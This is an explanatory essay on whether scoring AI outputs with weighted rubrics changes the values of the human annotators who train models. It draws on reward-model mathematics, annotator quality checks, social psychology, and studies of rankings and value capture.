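# Do Rating Rubrics Change the Values of the People Who Give Feedback to AI Models?

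## How do annotators use rubrics to rate AI outputs?

As part of training AI models such as ChatGPT, companies pay people, known as annotators, to rate what the models write, and then adjust the models to produce more of what the annotators rated highly. Many annotators work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points or weights for scoring an output. For instance, accuracy might count for half the score and clarity for somewhat less.

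Many people now do this work. Some OpenAI projects have more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited by the journalist Joseph Cox in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI, supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with tens of thousands of part-time experts.

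Someone who scores answers against the same few criteria week after week might start to judge quality by them, at work and elsewhere. Or they might use the criteria only for the job and keep their own idea of quality. No published study appears to have tested this directly on AI annotators, so the evidence has to come from research on exam markers, other kinds of judges and volunteers in psychology experiments. How well that research applies to annotators depends on what they do all day and how their employers check it.

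### From a rating to a trained model

Suppose a model has produced two answers to the same prompt. An annotator reads both and records which is better. The company collects many such records and uses them to train a second model, the reward model, whose only job is to predict how people would score an output. Nathan Lambert, in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, sets out the usual formula, which two statisticians, Bradley and Terry, published in 1952. The reward model assigns each answer a number, r, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

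P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two numbers are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A's number is higher by 1, the probability is about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the numbers so that these probabilities match the annotators' choices as closely as possible.

At that point the company no longer needs an annotator for every answer. It has the original model write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each score combines whatever influenced the annotators' choices into one number. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length as influences, along with the annotator's own culture and the layout of the rating screen. If a rubric changes which answers annotators choose, it also changes the reward model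 and then the model trained with it. Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

### Comparisons, overall scores and rubric scores

The simplest task for an annotator is a pairwise comparison, which means choosing the better of two outputs. On some rating screens, annotators also rate how much better it is. Anthropic used an eight-point scale that did not allow ties for its early Claude models, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allowed them. Lambert says almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

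A company can instead ask annotators to score a single answer, for example 4 out of 5. A score or a pairwise choice is a holistic judgment when the annotator gives one overall verdict without scoring separate criteria. In rubric scoring, the annotator scores each criterion, and the total is calculated using fixed weights. This is a different task from a plain comparison, and it may or may not produce better verdicts.

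Consider two answers to the same question, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Format | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 4.2 | 3.6 |

The sum for A is (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 5) = 4.2. The sum for B is (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 2) = 3.6. The answers tie on accuracy and clarity, so the 0.6 gap comes entirely from format.

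Suppose B is also the more insightful answer, because it addresses the central issue in the question and A doesn't. The rubric has no line for insight, so an annotator who notices this can't score it, and A still wins. If asked simply which answer is better, the same annotator might well pick B. A fairly small change to the rubric would close the gap. The two answers would tie if insight carried a sixth of the total weight, with the other weights scaled down to make room, and A earned 2 for it and B earned 5.

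### The annotator's routine

Annotators score a model's outputs using a rubric, and their employers evaluate them largely by how closely their scores match the ones the rubric is supposed to produce.

Annotators start by reading detailed guidelines, which the company and its data supplier agree on for each task and outsiders rarely see. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes a leaked set from OpenAI. Contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize what they believe the user wants, and then rate and critique several replies from ChatGPT. The guide defines an excellent response as one that reflects the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm." Contractors still have to use a good deal of their own judgment, since sensible people will differ on how much warmth is appropriate. Nieman Lab reports that Eliza Partika, a freelance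 journalist, does similar work with a rubric in half-hour blocks on the gig platform Outlier, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour.

Annotators then take a qualification test, and the employer needs a measure of agreement to score it. Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects that share for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), which studied the sentiment of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, admitted only annotators who reached a kappa of 0.65 in a trial round. All 14 candidates passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. They labeled human comments rather than AI outputs, but the routine is much the same.

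Annotators often calibrate before or during the real work by going through some items together and agreeing on how to read the criteria. The graduate students who rated outputs for *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) reviewed a pilot set as a group and talked through each line of the rubric before scoring alone. Such discussions can greatly increase agreement. For *ProcessPrefBench* (2026), two annotators gave scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well an answer met particular preferences. Their agreement on the first attempt, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was only 0.27. They discussed where the boundaries of the scale lay, rescored the same items, and reached 0.72. That second figure is uncertain, with a range of 0.52 to 0.87, because it is based on just 44 pairs of scores, and the annotators had already seen the items. It's also impossible to tell from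 the scores whether either annotator had changed their mind or had just learned what to write.

Once the work is under way, the employer mixes in gold items, which have a known approved answer, to check whether the annotator is still rating accurately. In the Bangladesh project, gold items made up 2 percent of the material. *Play Favorites* (2025) included answers designed to deserve a low rating on a particular criterion, removed annotators who repeatedly missed them, and had others redo the work. It applied a looser standard to a separate gold set, where three experts scored each answer and any rating between their lowest and highest scores counted as accurate.

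Employers also compare annotators with one another, and may drop those who disagree with the rest too often. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) collected 1,149,144 ratings of AI-made pictures of people wearing clothes. The researchers dropped anyone who failed five easy test items, gave the same response more than 80 percent of the time, or disagreed with the majority in more than 60 percent of cases. That left 480,412 ratings, about 42 percent. They then discarded questionnaires with low agreement, and the average on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles more than two raters, rose from 0.286 to 0.550. Some of that rise is automatic, since removing people who disagree raises agreement. Many of those people were surely careless, but the majority rule could also remove an annotator who keeps noticing something that the others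 miss.

Other projects filter more lightly. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) employed 46 contractors with degrees at $35 an hour. It allowed annotators to be excluded for low agreement with others, but their managers excluded only one further person, whose 14 reviews would have moved the main result by 0.1 percentage points. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which set out to collect varied preferences, removed more than 350 people for failing attention tests or giving poor written reasons for their choices. Checks like these seem better at catching carelessness without penalizing unusual taste.

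Annotators who make too many errors are sometimes retrained instead of removed. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, annotators whose agreement fell too low had to stop, retrain on the kind of case they had got wrong, and qualify again. Two people labeled every comment, and a senior validator resolved disagreements. On the OpenAI projects, contractors review other contractors' work, partly to catch people who use AI to do it, and Cox found that several had lost their jobs for using AI. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one, which helps explain why employers use these checks.

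These checks give annotators a good financial reason to score the approved answer higher, whatever they think of it. Suppose the pair of answers in the table is used as a gold item, with A as the approved winner. If an annotator is impressed by B's insight and scores it higher, the employer sees an error, and a few more like it could lead to retraining or removal. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, unpaid training time and loss of access to work among the problems of the job.

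### Rubrics as rewards

A newer method uses the rubric itself as the training signal instead of a reward model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one version, in which every prompt gets its own list of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. An AI judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer that meets one essential and one important criterion but misses an optional one earns 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85. A separate category covers pitfalls to avoid.

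The researchers also gave the judge the whole list and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better than the fixed sum. Compared with a judge that used no rubric, this method brought relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a test based on medical conversations, and 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Using one generic rubric for every prompt, like the three-line rubric in the table, worked less well than using a separate rubric for each prompt, because the generic rubric left out what particular questions required.

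*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a June 2026 survey of the field, describes rubric rewards used for tasks that have no automatic check and alongside the right-or-wrong checks used in mathematics. It also reports that combining rubric rewards with right-or-wrong checks can work better than using either alone.

People still take part, but often by writing the criteria instead of labeling preferences. Scale AI, the data company where the *Rubrics as Rewards* researchers work, describes this as becoming an "expert architect of the evaluation criteria." In the study, a model wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, and on a medical test these did about as well as rubrics written by people (35.9 percent against 34.8). Model-written rubrics made without reference answers scored 32.0 percent. Recruiters also advertise for experts to write criteria. In its *Management Consulting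 Expert* listing, Mercor promises consultants that their standards will "become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against." Briefly's *The laid-off lawyers and PhDs training AI to steal their careers*, a digest of a magazine feature, describes a project on which hundreds of people wrote prompts, then ideal responses, then a detailed checklist defining each ideal response. This matters for any study of whether annotators absorb a rubric, because a consultant whose taste matches a rubric they wrote may have had that taste all along.

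Annotators also still apply criteria written by other people, and *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes this work in unusual detail. The researchers needed reliable human labels to test how well AI judges check the work of AI agents. Each of their 2,458 items paired a long research report or the record of a coding session with one criterion, and the annotator had to say whether the output met it. The researchers tested nine professional teams on pilot items and hired the most accurate team for each kind of material. Both scored above 90 percent. The instructions told annotators to judge only the one criterion, not the overall quality of the output, and to add no requirements of their own.

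The hired annotators and an internal group then each labeled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4 percent of items, with a kappa of 0.808, which implies chance alone would have produced agreement on about half. The researchers rechecked every disagreement before deciding the final label. The annotation took about 500 hours of skilled work, or about twelve minutes an item. At a US rate of $49 an hour, that work was worth roughly $24,500, or about ten dollars an item.

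Agreement was this high partly because the researchers removed criteria that were subjective, ambiguous, or impossible to verify from the material. A criterion such as "the answer is insightful" would probably have been removed. On the remaining criteria, the best AI judges came close to the human annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7 on the research reports, where the human labels averaged 94.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4 on the coding sessions, compared with 90.5 for humans. One of the models' two main faults was adding requirements that the criterion did not contain, which the annotators' instructions expressly prohibited.

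## What would count as a change in an annotator's values?

Suppose an annotator has spent six months scoring answers with the three-line rubric for accuracy, clarity and format. Before taking the job, they would have preferred answer B, the insightful one, but now they score answer A higher. That score alone is no evidence about their values, because the employer's checks reward it. The evidence has to come from what they prefer when nothing depends on their choice, and even then several different changes could lead them to pick A.

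### Four changes that can look alike

The simplest possibility is that the annotator is only complying, applying the rubric because the job requires it while keeping their own view. To detect this, a researcher would ask for a verdict that the employer will never see. An annotator who was only complying will go back to B.

An annotator who still picks A may have learned to notice things they used to miss. Months of checking accuracy can teach someone to spot a wrong date, and an answer with a wrong date may deserve to lose by the standards they already had. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people who labeled the same texts twice for techniques of social influence agreed only modestly with their own earlier labels (0.442 on Krippendorff's alpha), which could reflect new skill, inconsistency or both. One way to separate noticing from valuing is to point out the wrong date both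 to rubric-trained annotators and to people who have never used the rubric. If the two groups then give the same verdicts, they differed only in what they noticed. If the rubric-trained annotators still give format more weight than other people who can see it equally well, something other than what they notice has changed.

The annotator may prefer A because of a changed belief about what good work is. They may now think that tidy formatting helps readers find what they need, and choose A for the readers' sake. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, give a similar example, in which someone switches from choosing oranges to choosing apples after working out that oranges don't sell, though their taste in fruit hasn't changed. To test for this, we could show the annotator good evidence that readers get more out of B. Someone who had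 changed only their belief about readers should return to B, while someone who had come to like tidy answers for their own sake would have no reason to. This is probably the hardest of the tests to interpret, because people often hold on to beliefs despite evidence against them.

The remaining possibility is a changed preference, which must both last after the job ends and affect judgments unrelated to it, such as how the annotator reads a colleague's report. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) shows why lasting isn't enough. Participants played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. People who believed their choices would train an AI refused unfair splits more often, even though this cost them money. They kept doing so when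 they came back to play again, although the researchers had told them that their choices would no longer train anything.

Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit. The participants played the same game both times, so they could have repeated a routine without caring more about fairness than before. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 people each. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, but Kool suggested that they "could just be taking the easy way out." An annotator who keeps choosing tidy answers on a familiar rating screen could be doing the same. If they also choose tidier letters, essays and reviews elsewhere, habit is a much less likely explanation.

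### Compliance, identification and internalization

The standard distinction in psychology, from Kelman's *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958), is between three ways of accepting influence. People comply to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment. They identify when they accept influence to maintain a relationship or role that is part of how they see themselves. They internalize when the new behavior or opinion fits their own values.

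Kelman distinguished the kinds of influence by the conditions under which each should appear. *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (Kelman, 2006) describes the original experiment, in which Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker came across as having control over rewards, one as attractive, one as credible, and one as none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. For one, the speaker was on their minds and would have access to their answers; for another, the speaker was on their minds but wouldn't have access; and for a third, neither was true.

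The results matched Kelman's predictions. Students who had heard the speaker who controlled rewards expressed the new opinion only when that speaker was watching. Those who had heard the attractive speaker expressed it whenever they had the speaker in mind, and those who had heard the credible speaker expressed it in all three conditions.

Identification with the role complicates research on annotators. Someone who takes pride in being a good annotator, and who talks with others on the same project, might sincerely prefer A when thinking as an annotator and B outside work. They would answer even a private survey as an annotator if it carried the employer's logo. To rule this out, a researcher would have to hide any connection between the survey and the job.

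Kelman's work also gives some reason to expect compliance from annotators. Through its checks, the employer controls rewards and limits the answers an annotator can safely give. In an experiment Kelman published in 1953, seventh-graders heard a message about comic books that contradicted their views, then wrote essays on the subject. Some were strongly encouraged to support the message and promised an attractive reward for doing so, while others had much more freedom. The students under pressure conformed more in their essays, but the freer students changed their attitudes more. If annotation works the same way, strict checking could produce very consistent scores while leaving annotators' own views largely unchanged.

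Kelman's model may not work the same way for annotators, because he designed it around a single persuasive message and they apply the same criteria thousands of times. Annotators also hear reasons for the criteria. A respected colleague who explains in a calibration meeting why format helps readers is relying on credibility, which is the condition for internalization. In a 1960 experiment, Kelman linked one version of a message about a new science education program to groups that the listeners admired or disliked, and another to the value of personal responsibility. The attitudes produced by the appeal to values depended less on having the speaker in mind, and people extended them more readily to other issues.

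Kelman uses "internalization" to mean accepting something because it fits values a person already has, which is narrower than the ordinary sense. An annotator who has always cared about readers, and who learns from the rubric that formatting helps them, has internalized the rubric in Kelman's sense without changing any basic value. So an opinion that the annotator still holds in private could be a changed belief about what makes work good, and Kelman's three questionnaires can't distinguish that from a changed preference.

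### A simple model of a partial shift

A preference can also change partway. The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its central quantity in annotators. Let V be the annotator's own judgment of an answer before the job and S the rubric score. The later judgment is

(1 − λ)V + λS

where λ (lambda) runs from 0, for an annotator whose judgment hasn't moved, to 1, for one who now judges exactly as the rubric does.

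Suppose V gives accuracy a weight of 0.4, clarity 0.2, insight 0.4 and format 0. Both answers score 4 for accuracy and clarity, but A scores 2 for insight and B scores 5. V is then 1.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 3.2 for A and 1.6 + 0.8 + 2.0 = 4.4 for B. The rubric scores are 4.2 for A and 3.6 for B. For a given λ, A's combined score is 3.2 + λ and B's is 4.4 − 0.8λ, so the two are equal when 1.8λ = 1.2. The preference switches to A when λ exceeds 2/3.

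The last column of the table shows how often such an annotator would still choose B, assuming these scores can be used directly in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| λ | Score for A | Score for B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 4.40 | 77% |
| 0.25 | 3.45 | 4.20 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 3.70 | 4.00 | 57% |
| 2/3 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 50% |
| 1 | 4.20 | 3.60 | 35% |

An annotator could move halfway toward agreeing with the rubric and still choose B more than half the time. A study that checked only for reversed verdicts would miss this change, so a good study has to count choices over many pairs.

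In this model, a new skill could also easily be mistaken for a new preference. Suppose the annotator keeps the same weights but learns to check facts, and finds that B deserves 1 for accuracy instead of 4. V for B falls from 4.4 to 3.2, the same as V for A. The annotator is now equally likely to choose either answer, just as they would be if λ were 2/3. The test material should therefore contain no errors that only a trained annotator would catch.

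Psychologists have measured something very close to λ in another setting. In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* (Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2015), 27 people chose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. They then made the same kind of choice for a partner, guessing what the partner would want and learning after each guess what the partner had picked, before choosing for themselves again. The partner was in fact a computer simulation with very different preferences. The researchers divided the change in each person's own impatience by the original difference between that person's impatience and the partner's. This ratio is λ with the partner's preferences in place of the rubric, and on average it was clearly above zero.

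A control task is more relevant to rubrics because its participants applied an external rule instead of working out what somebody wanted. About 25 people saw the same choices as dots on a chart and learned from feedback which side of an invisible line each dot fell on. They responded in the same way as the other participants, but their own preferences didn't shift detectably.

Annotators do both kinds of work. Checking whether an answer meets a criterion resembles the task with the line. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily begin by summarizing what a real user wants, which resembles choosing for a partner. If Garvert and colleagues' result carries over, the second kind of work would be more likely to change an annotator's preferences. This is a guess based on small groups whose preferences the researchers tested soon afterwards, and 25 people are too few to rule out a modest shift in the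 control task.

### Was there a settled preference to change?

So far the annotator has had a clear prior preference for B, but many annotators may have had no firm view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that people often answer questions on which they hold no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude.

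Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets of human ratings on 100-point scales. PRISM contains ratings of AI replies in conversation, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The researchers paired very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20 percent of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36 percent of 673 pairs in PluriHarms. In one PRISM exchange, a user writes "Hello" and the AI offers to help. One annotator saw this exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

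The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given conflicting scores to an identical exchange. They classed 57 percent as non-attitudes and 32 percent as preferences constructed on the spot. Most of the others looked like confusion or carelessness, and only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view. These figures don't mean that most ratings have no real view behind them, because they cover only cases already known to be inconsistent. The researchers also sorted the cases partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

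Inconsistency affected the overall results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. They also report that mean ratings moved by 13.2 points, but in their detailed results, that number is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators, who rated prompts as more harmful, and the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about half that gap, or 6.6 points. With either figure, the inconsistency didn't cancel out as random noise would. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

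People may not hold firmly to a choice they have just made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choices. On four trials per person, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. They failed to notice 91 percent of these swaps, and many praised the response they had rejected. They would probably have noticed more swaps if they had held a strong, settled view about each pair. But missing a swap doesn't prove that they had no preference, because people can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked, and some of the explanations still matched the original choice.

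All this makes a simple before-and-after comparison unreliable. An annotator who rates the same greeting 10 in January and 100 in June will appear to have changed even if the rubric did nothing. It also means a rubric could affect people in two ways. It could replace a value, as when an annotator who reliably favored insight comes to favor format, or it could help form one, as when an annotator who had no view about format acquires one. C. Thi Nguyen's term "value capture", which refers to a simplified version of a person's values taking over their reasoning, describes replacing a value much better than forming one.

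Forming a preference isn't necessarily a loss. In *Consumption Vocabulary and Preference Formation*, West, Brown and Hoch (1996) gave some people a vocabulary that linked a product's features to how much they liked it. In two experiments, these people showed clearer and more consistent preferences than people without the vocabulary, and their consistency increased over time. A rubric is a vocabulary of this kind, but someone else has decided how much each feature counts, so annotators' preferences could become clearer and also lean toward the rubric.

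Uncertainty should also affect how far people move. Moutoussis and colleagues repeated the task of choosing for a partner with 738 people aged 14 to 24. They treated each person's taste as something the person is partly unsure of and learns about from others. In simplified form, their model gives

λ = u² / (u² + r²)

where u is how unsure people are of their own taste, and r is larger when the other person's choices are a poorer guide to it. With u = 1 and r² = 2, λ is 1/3. Doubling u to 2 gives 4/6, or 2/3, which in the earlier example is exactly where the preference between A and B tips over. The model described the participants' shifts well. If annotators treat a rubric as similar evidence about their own taste, the ones with the vaguest views should move furthest, and many of them will be forming a preference for the first time.

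A researcher can tell whether a rubric replaced a preference or formed a new one by showing people some pairs of responses more than once before they see the rubric. Someone who picks the same response nine times out of ten already has a preference that the rubric could replace, but someone who picks it five times out of ten has none, at least for that pair.

### The experiment that would decide it

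The decisive experiment would randomly assign people who have never worked as annotators to two groups. Both groups would rate the same AI answers for the same hours and pay, but one would score every answer with a rubric and the other would give each a single overall rating. Since both groups would get equal practice at reading AI answers, any later difference between them would come from the rubric.

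Before and after this work, everyone would make blind comparisons on unrelated material. If the job involved AI answers about health, they might compare short travel essays by human writers. In most pairs, one essay would do better on the rubric's criteria and the other on a quality the rubric omits, such as insight. Participants would see no rubric or sign of the employer, and would believe the comparisons belonged to a separate study. They would earn a flat rate whichever essays they chose. These precautions would remove the surveillance Kelman describes and as many reminders of the annotator's role as possible.

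A few additions to the study would separate the remaining explanations. The researchers could point out the relevant features in half of the pairs, to test whether noticing them explains the change. They could also ask participants which essay most readers would prefer, in addition to which one they prefer themselves, to test whether their beliefs about other readers had changed. Repeating some pairs at the start would show which participants already had a settled preference.

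Perhaps a month later, everyone would make more comparisons, with no rating work in between, because short-term shifts can fade. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a study that secretly swapped people's choices between faces, found no difference in their attractiveness ratings of the faces two weeks later.

Researchers have already used much of this design. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, 199 people classified items with or without help from a biased AI. The researchers then tested whether the AI's influence lasted after its help was removed and extended to new items. The closest template is *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning* (Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues, 2025). Its 200 participants played the ultimatum game for themselves, then made 100 decisions on behalf of another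 player with feedback on what that player wanted, and then played for themselves again.

Half of the participants served a player who refused unfair splits in that player's own favor. These participants' own refusals of such splits rose by 10 to 15 percentage points more than the other half's, though each refusal cost them money. In a second experiment, participants received no feedback on the most extreme splits, and their refusals of those rose too. This is evidence of transfer within the game, but there was no delayed retest. Zhang and colleagues also want a stricter control group, because the comparison group was learning from a player who also had firm preferences.

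The experiment on rubrics would need a fairly large number of people, because the effect could be small. Suppose the holistic group chooses the essay with the higher rubric score 50 percent of the time, and the rubric group does so 55 percent of the time. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent judgments in each group is

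n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560

But judgments from the same person aren't independent. The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in judgments comes from differences between people, and 0.05 is a plausible guess. If each person makes 40 judgments, the required number of judgments per group rises by a factor of 1 + (40 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.95, to about 4,600, or about 115 annotators per group. If a fifth of them don't return for the retest, the researchers would have to start with about 144 per group.

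Asking each person for 200 judgments would only reduce the number of people needed per group from 115 to about 85. The assumed correlation matters more, since a value of 0.10 would raise the number from 115 to about 191.

The researchers should also use pairs whose rubric scores differ widely, because the experiment could then detect a smaller λ. Suppose people begin evenly split on a pair, under the same assumptions as the λ table. If the two essays' rubric scores differ by 2 points, a λ of only 0.1 would produce the 55 percent. If the scores differ by 0.6, as they do for answers A and B, λ would have to be about 1/3.

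Groups of 115 are only slightly larger than those in Zhang and colleagues' study. The main difficulty would be running the experiment for long enough, because finding no effect after an afternoon of rubric scoring would reveal little about people who do it for months. A company that already employs thousands of annotators could do this more easily than a university, by randomly assigning new recruits to one kind of rating or the other for their first few weeks.

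## Why might scoring by fixed criteria change what people care about?

No experiment has tested whether scoring by fixed criteria changes what annotators care about. But sociologists and philosophers have long studied how people respond to being scored, and their work gives reasons both to expect such a change and to doubt it. The main ideas are commensuration, reactivity and value capture. They overlap a good deal, but commensuration describes a change in how people compare things, reactivity a change in how they behave when they are measured, and value capture a change in what they want.

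### Putting different qualities on one scale

*Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines commensuration as the comparison of different things according to a common metric. A weighted rubric compares the qualities of an answer in this way. In the three-line rubric, accuracy has a weight of 0.5 and format 0.2, so one point of accuracy is worth 2.5 points of format. Everyone who uses the rubric applies that ratio, even if the person who wrote the rubric never thought about it.

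Suppose a rubric weights accuracy at 0.5, clarity at 0.3 and format at 0.2. An answer that scores 1 for accuracy and 5 for both clarity and format gets 3.0, and so does an accurate but clumsy answer that scores 4, 2 and 2. Many people would refuse to call these answers equally good, especially if the question were about the dose of a drug. They would be treating accuracy as incommensurable with format, at least below some level of accuracy. Espeland and Stevens discuss the intellectual and political stakes of claiming that things are incommensurable. An annotator can't make that claim on a screen that accepts only scores.

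Espeland and Stevens also analyze commensuration as a form of power. With a rubric, that power belongs to whoever sets the weights, and their reasons may be hard to recover later. Goodale (2023), in *Justice in the Vernacular*, discusses the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry's finding that human rights indicators depend on an elaborate and largely hidden process of commensuration. Similarly, annotators who receive a finished rubric often know how many points formatting is worth without having seen how that was decided.

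A common scale also leaves out information. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was the amount of land needed to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in a desert, and only people who knew the area could say how big it should be. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can count acres without knowing anything about the soil, but can't tell from the count how many families the land can feed.

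Whether an answer shows insight by addressing the central issue depends on the question, and a judge has to know the subject to tell. Format can be scored in much the same way across questions, with less knowledge of the subject. A company that wants thousands of contractors to score alike therefore has good reason to prefer criteria like format. Peng and colleagues removed subjective criteria before their annotators started work.

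Commensuration doesn't necessarily change anyone's values, since an annotator can leave insight out of a score and still care about it. It gives a reason to expect a change only if people gradually stop looking for what they never get to record. Michael Sauder, a sociologist who studies rankings, describes something like this in an interview, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). He says that once a university committee asks for a number, it discusses only the number, and only people with time to spare ask what went into it. Annotators with a few minutes for each answer also have little time to spare.

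### What rankings did to law schools

Reactivity means that people change their behavior because they are being measured or evaluated. The best-known study of it is Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's work on how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings, which they published in a 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*, and extended in a 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*. They interviewed deans and other administrators, and studied online discussions among prospective students. The rankings were still fairly new, so people who had worked in law schools for a long time could describe the job before and after the rankings appeared. Several schools refused to take part because they were anxious about the effects of being studied.

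Before U.S. News ranked them all by one formula, law schools pursued different missions. Some focused on academic research or corporate law, others on activism or serving their local communities. According to Nguyen's summary of the study, the formula depends mostly on incoming students' grades and admission-test scores and on graduates' employment rate. A school whose mission was to admit people the profession had historically excluded could therefore fall in the rankings by succeeding at that mission. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools abandoned their original missions and reorganized their admissions and teaching around the formula.

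They explain this by two mechanisms. The first is commensuration. A single number ranked every school against every other, so one could rise only if another fell. The second is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a belief brings about the facts that confirm it. Suppose a school drops a few places for some trivial reason. Because people believe the ranking, donors give less and strong applicants go elsewhere. The next class really is weaker, and the formula counts its lower test scores, so the school drops again.

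The effect on the deans' values is less clear. Many of them could explain exactly what the ranking left out, and at first some tried to resist it. They gave in because applicants believed the ranking and the deans had no control over that. Espeland describes the anxiety of people who think they know what is best for a school and can't do it. In Kelman's terms this is compliance, because the deans still disagreed privately.

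Law schools may have come to accept the rankings largely by replacing people who remembered life without them, and less by changing those people's minds. Ossandón and colleagues discuss associate deans who knew of colleagues fired because their numbers weren't high enough, and Sauder recalls that people who were good at managing the numbers were taking over these jobs. Candidates for dean now have to explain what they would do about the rankings or the school's reputation. Sauder suspects that newer deans question the rankings less, though he says somebody would have to check.

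Espeland now thinks the reactivity model understates how much numbers help create what they measure. This could matter for annotators who start with no settled view. Few people had firm ideas about what makes a good chatbot answer before the job existed, and for some annotators "quality" might be what they learned to look for from their first rubric.

### Value capture

Nguyen considers the prospective students in the law-school study, but not the administrators, a clear example of value capture. Many of the students seemed to want the "best" school as defined by the list, when they might have asked themselves what they wanted from a legal education. The administrators faced bad incentives, but their own values may have stayed the same.

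His definition has three conditions. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Second, their surroundings present an explicit version of some value, typically simplified, standardized or numerical. Third, that version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant area of life.

Nguyen uses "capture" both for people who lose a value they already held and for people who adopt a ready-made value as a shortcut while still working out their own. The term could therefore apply to an annotator who had no prior view about format. It also applies when people consent, as those who buy a Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, often do because they hope to start caring about their step count.

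Capture can change how people judge work without changing the values they state. Nguyen calls this "application capture" and imagines an academic who still claims to care about truth and understanding, but judges each finished article by its citations and the rank of the journal. Similarly, an annotator might tell a researcher that insight matters most, but then choose the answer that better fits the rubric over the more insightful one. Blind comparisons between essays could detect this change, which a questionnaire about values would miss.

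Nguyen thinks people swap a good value for a cruder one partly because the cruder one appeals to them in their private thinking. People are readier to accept a claim when it is easy to process, and psychologists have shown that even a more legible font can have this effect. Numbers are familiar and easy to process, so a school's rank can seem more trustworthy than a vague sense that the school would suit you. Clear targets are also enjoyable. In games, which Nguyen has written about at length, players know exactly what they are trying to do and how well they are doing it. He thinks people who adopt a metric as their own get some of the same pleasure from ordinary life.

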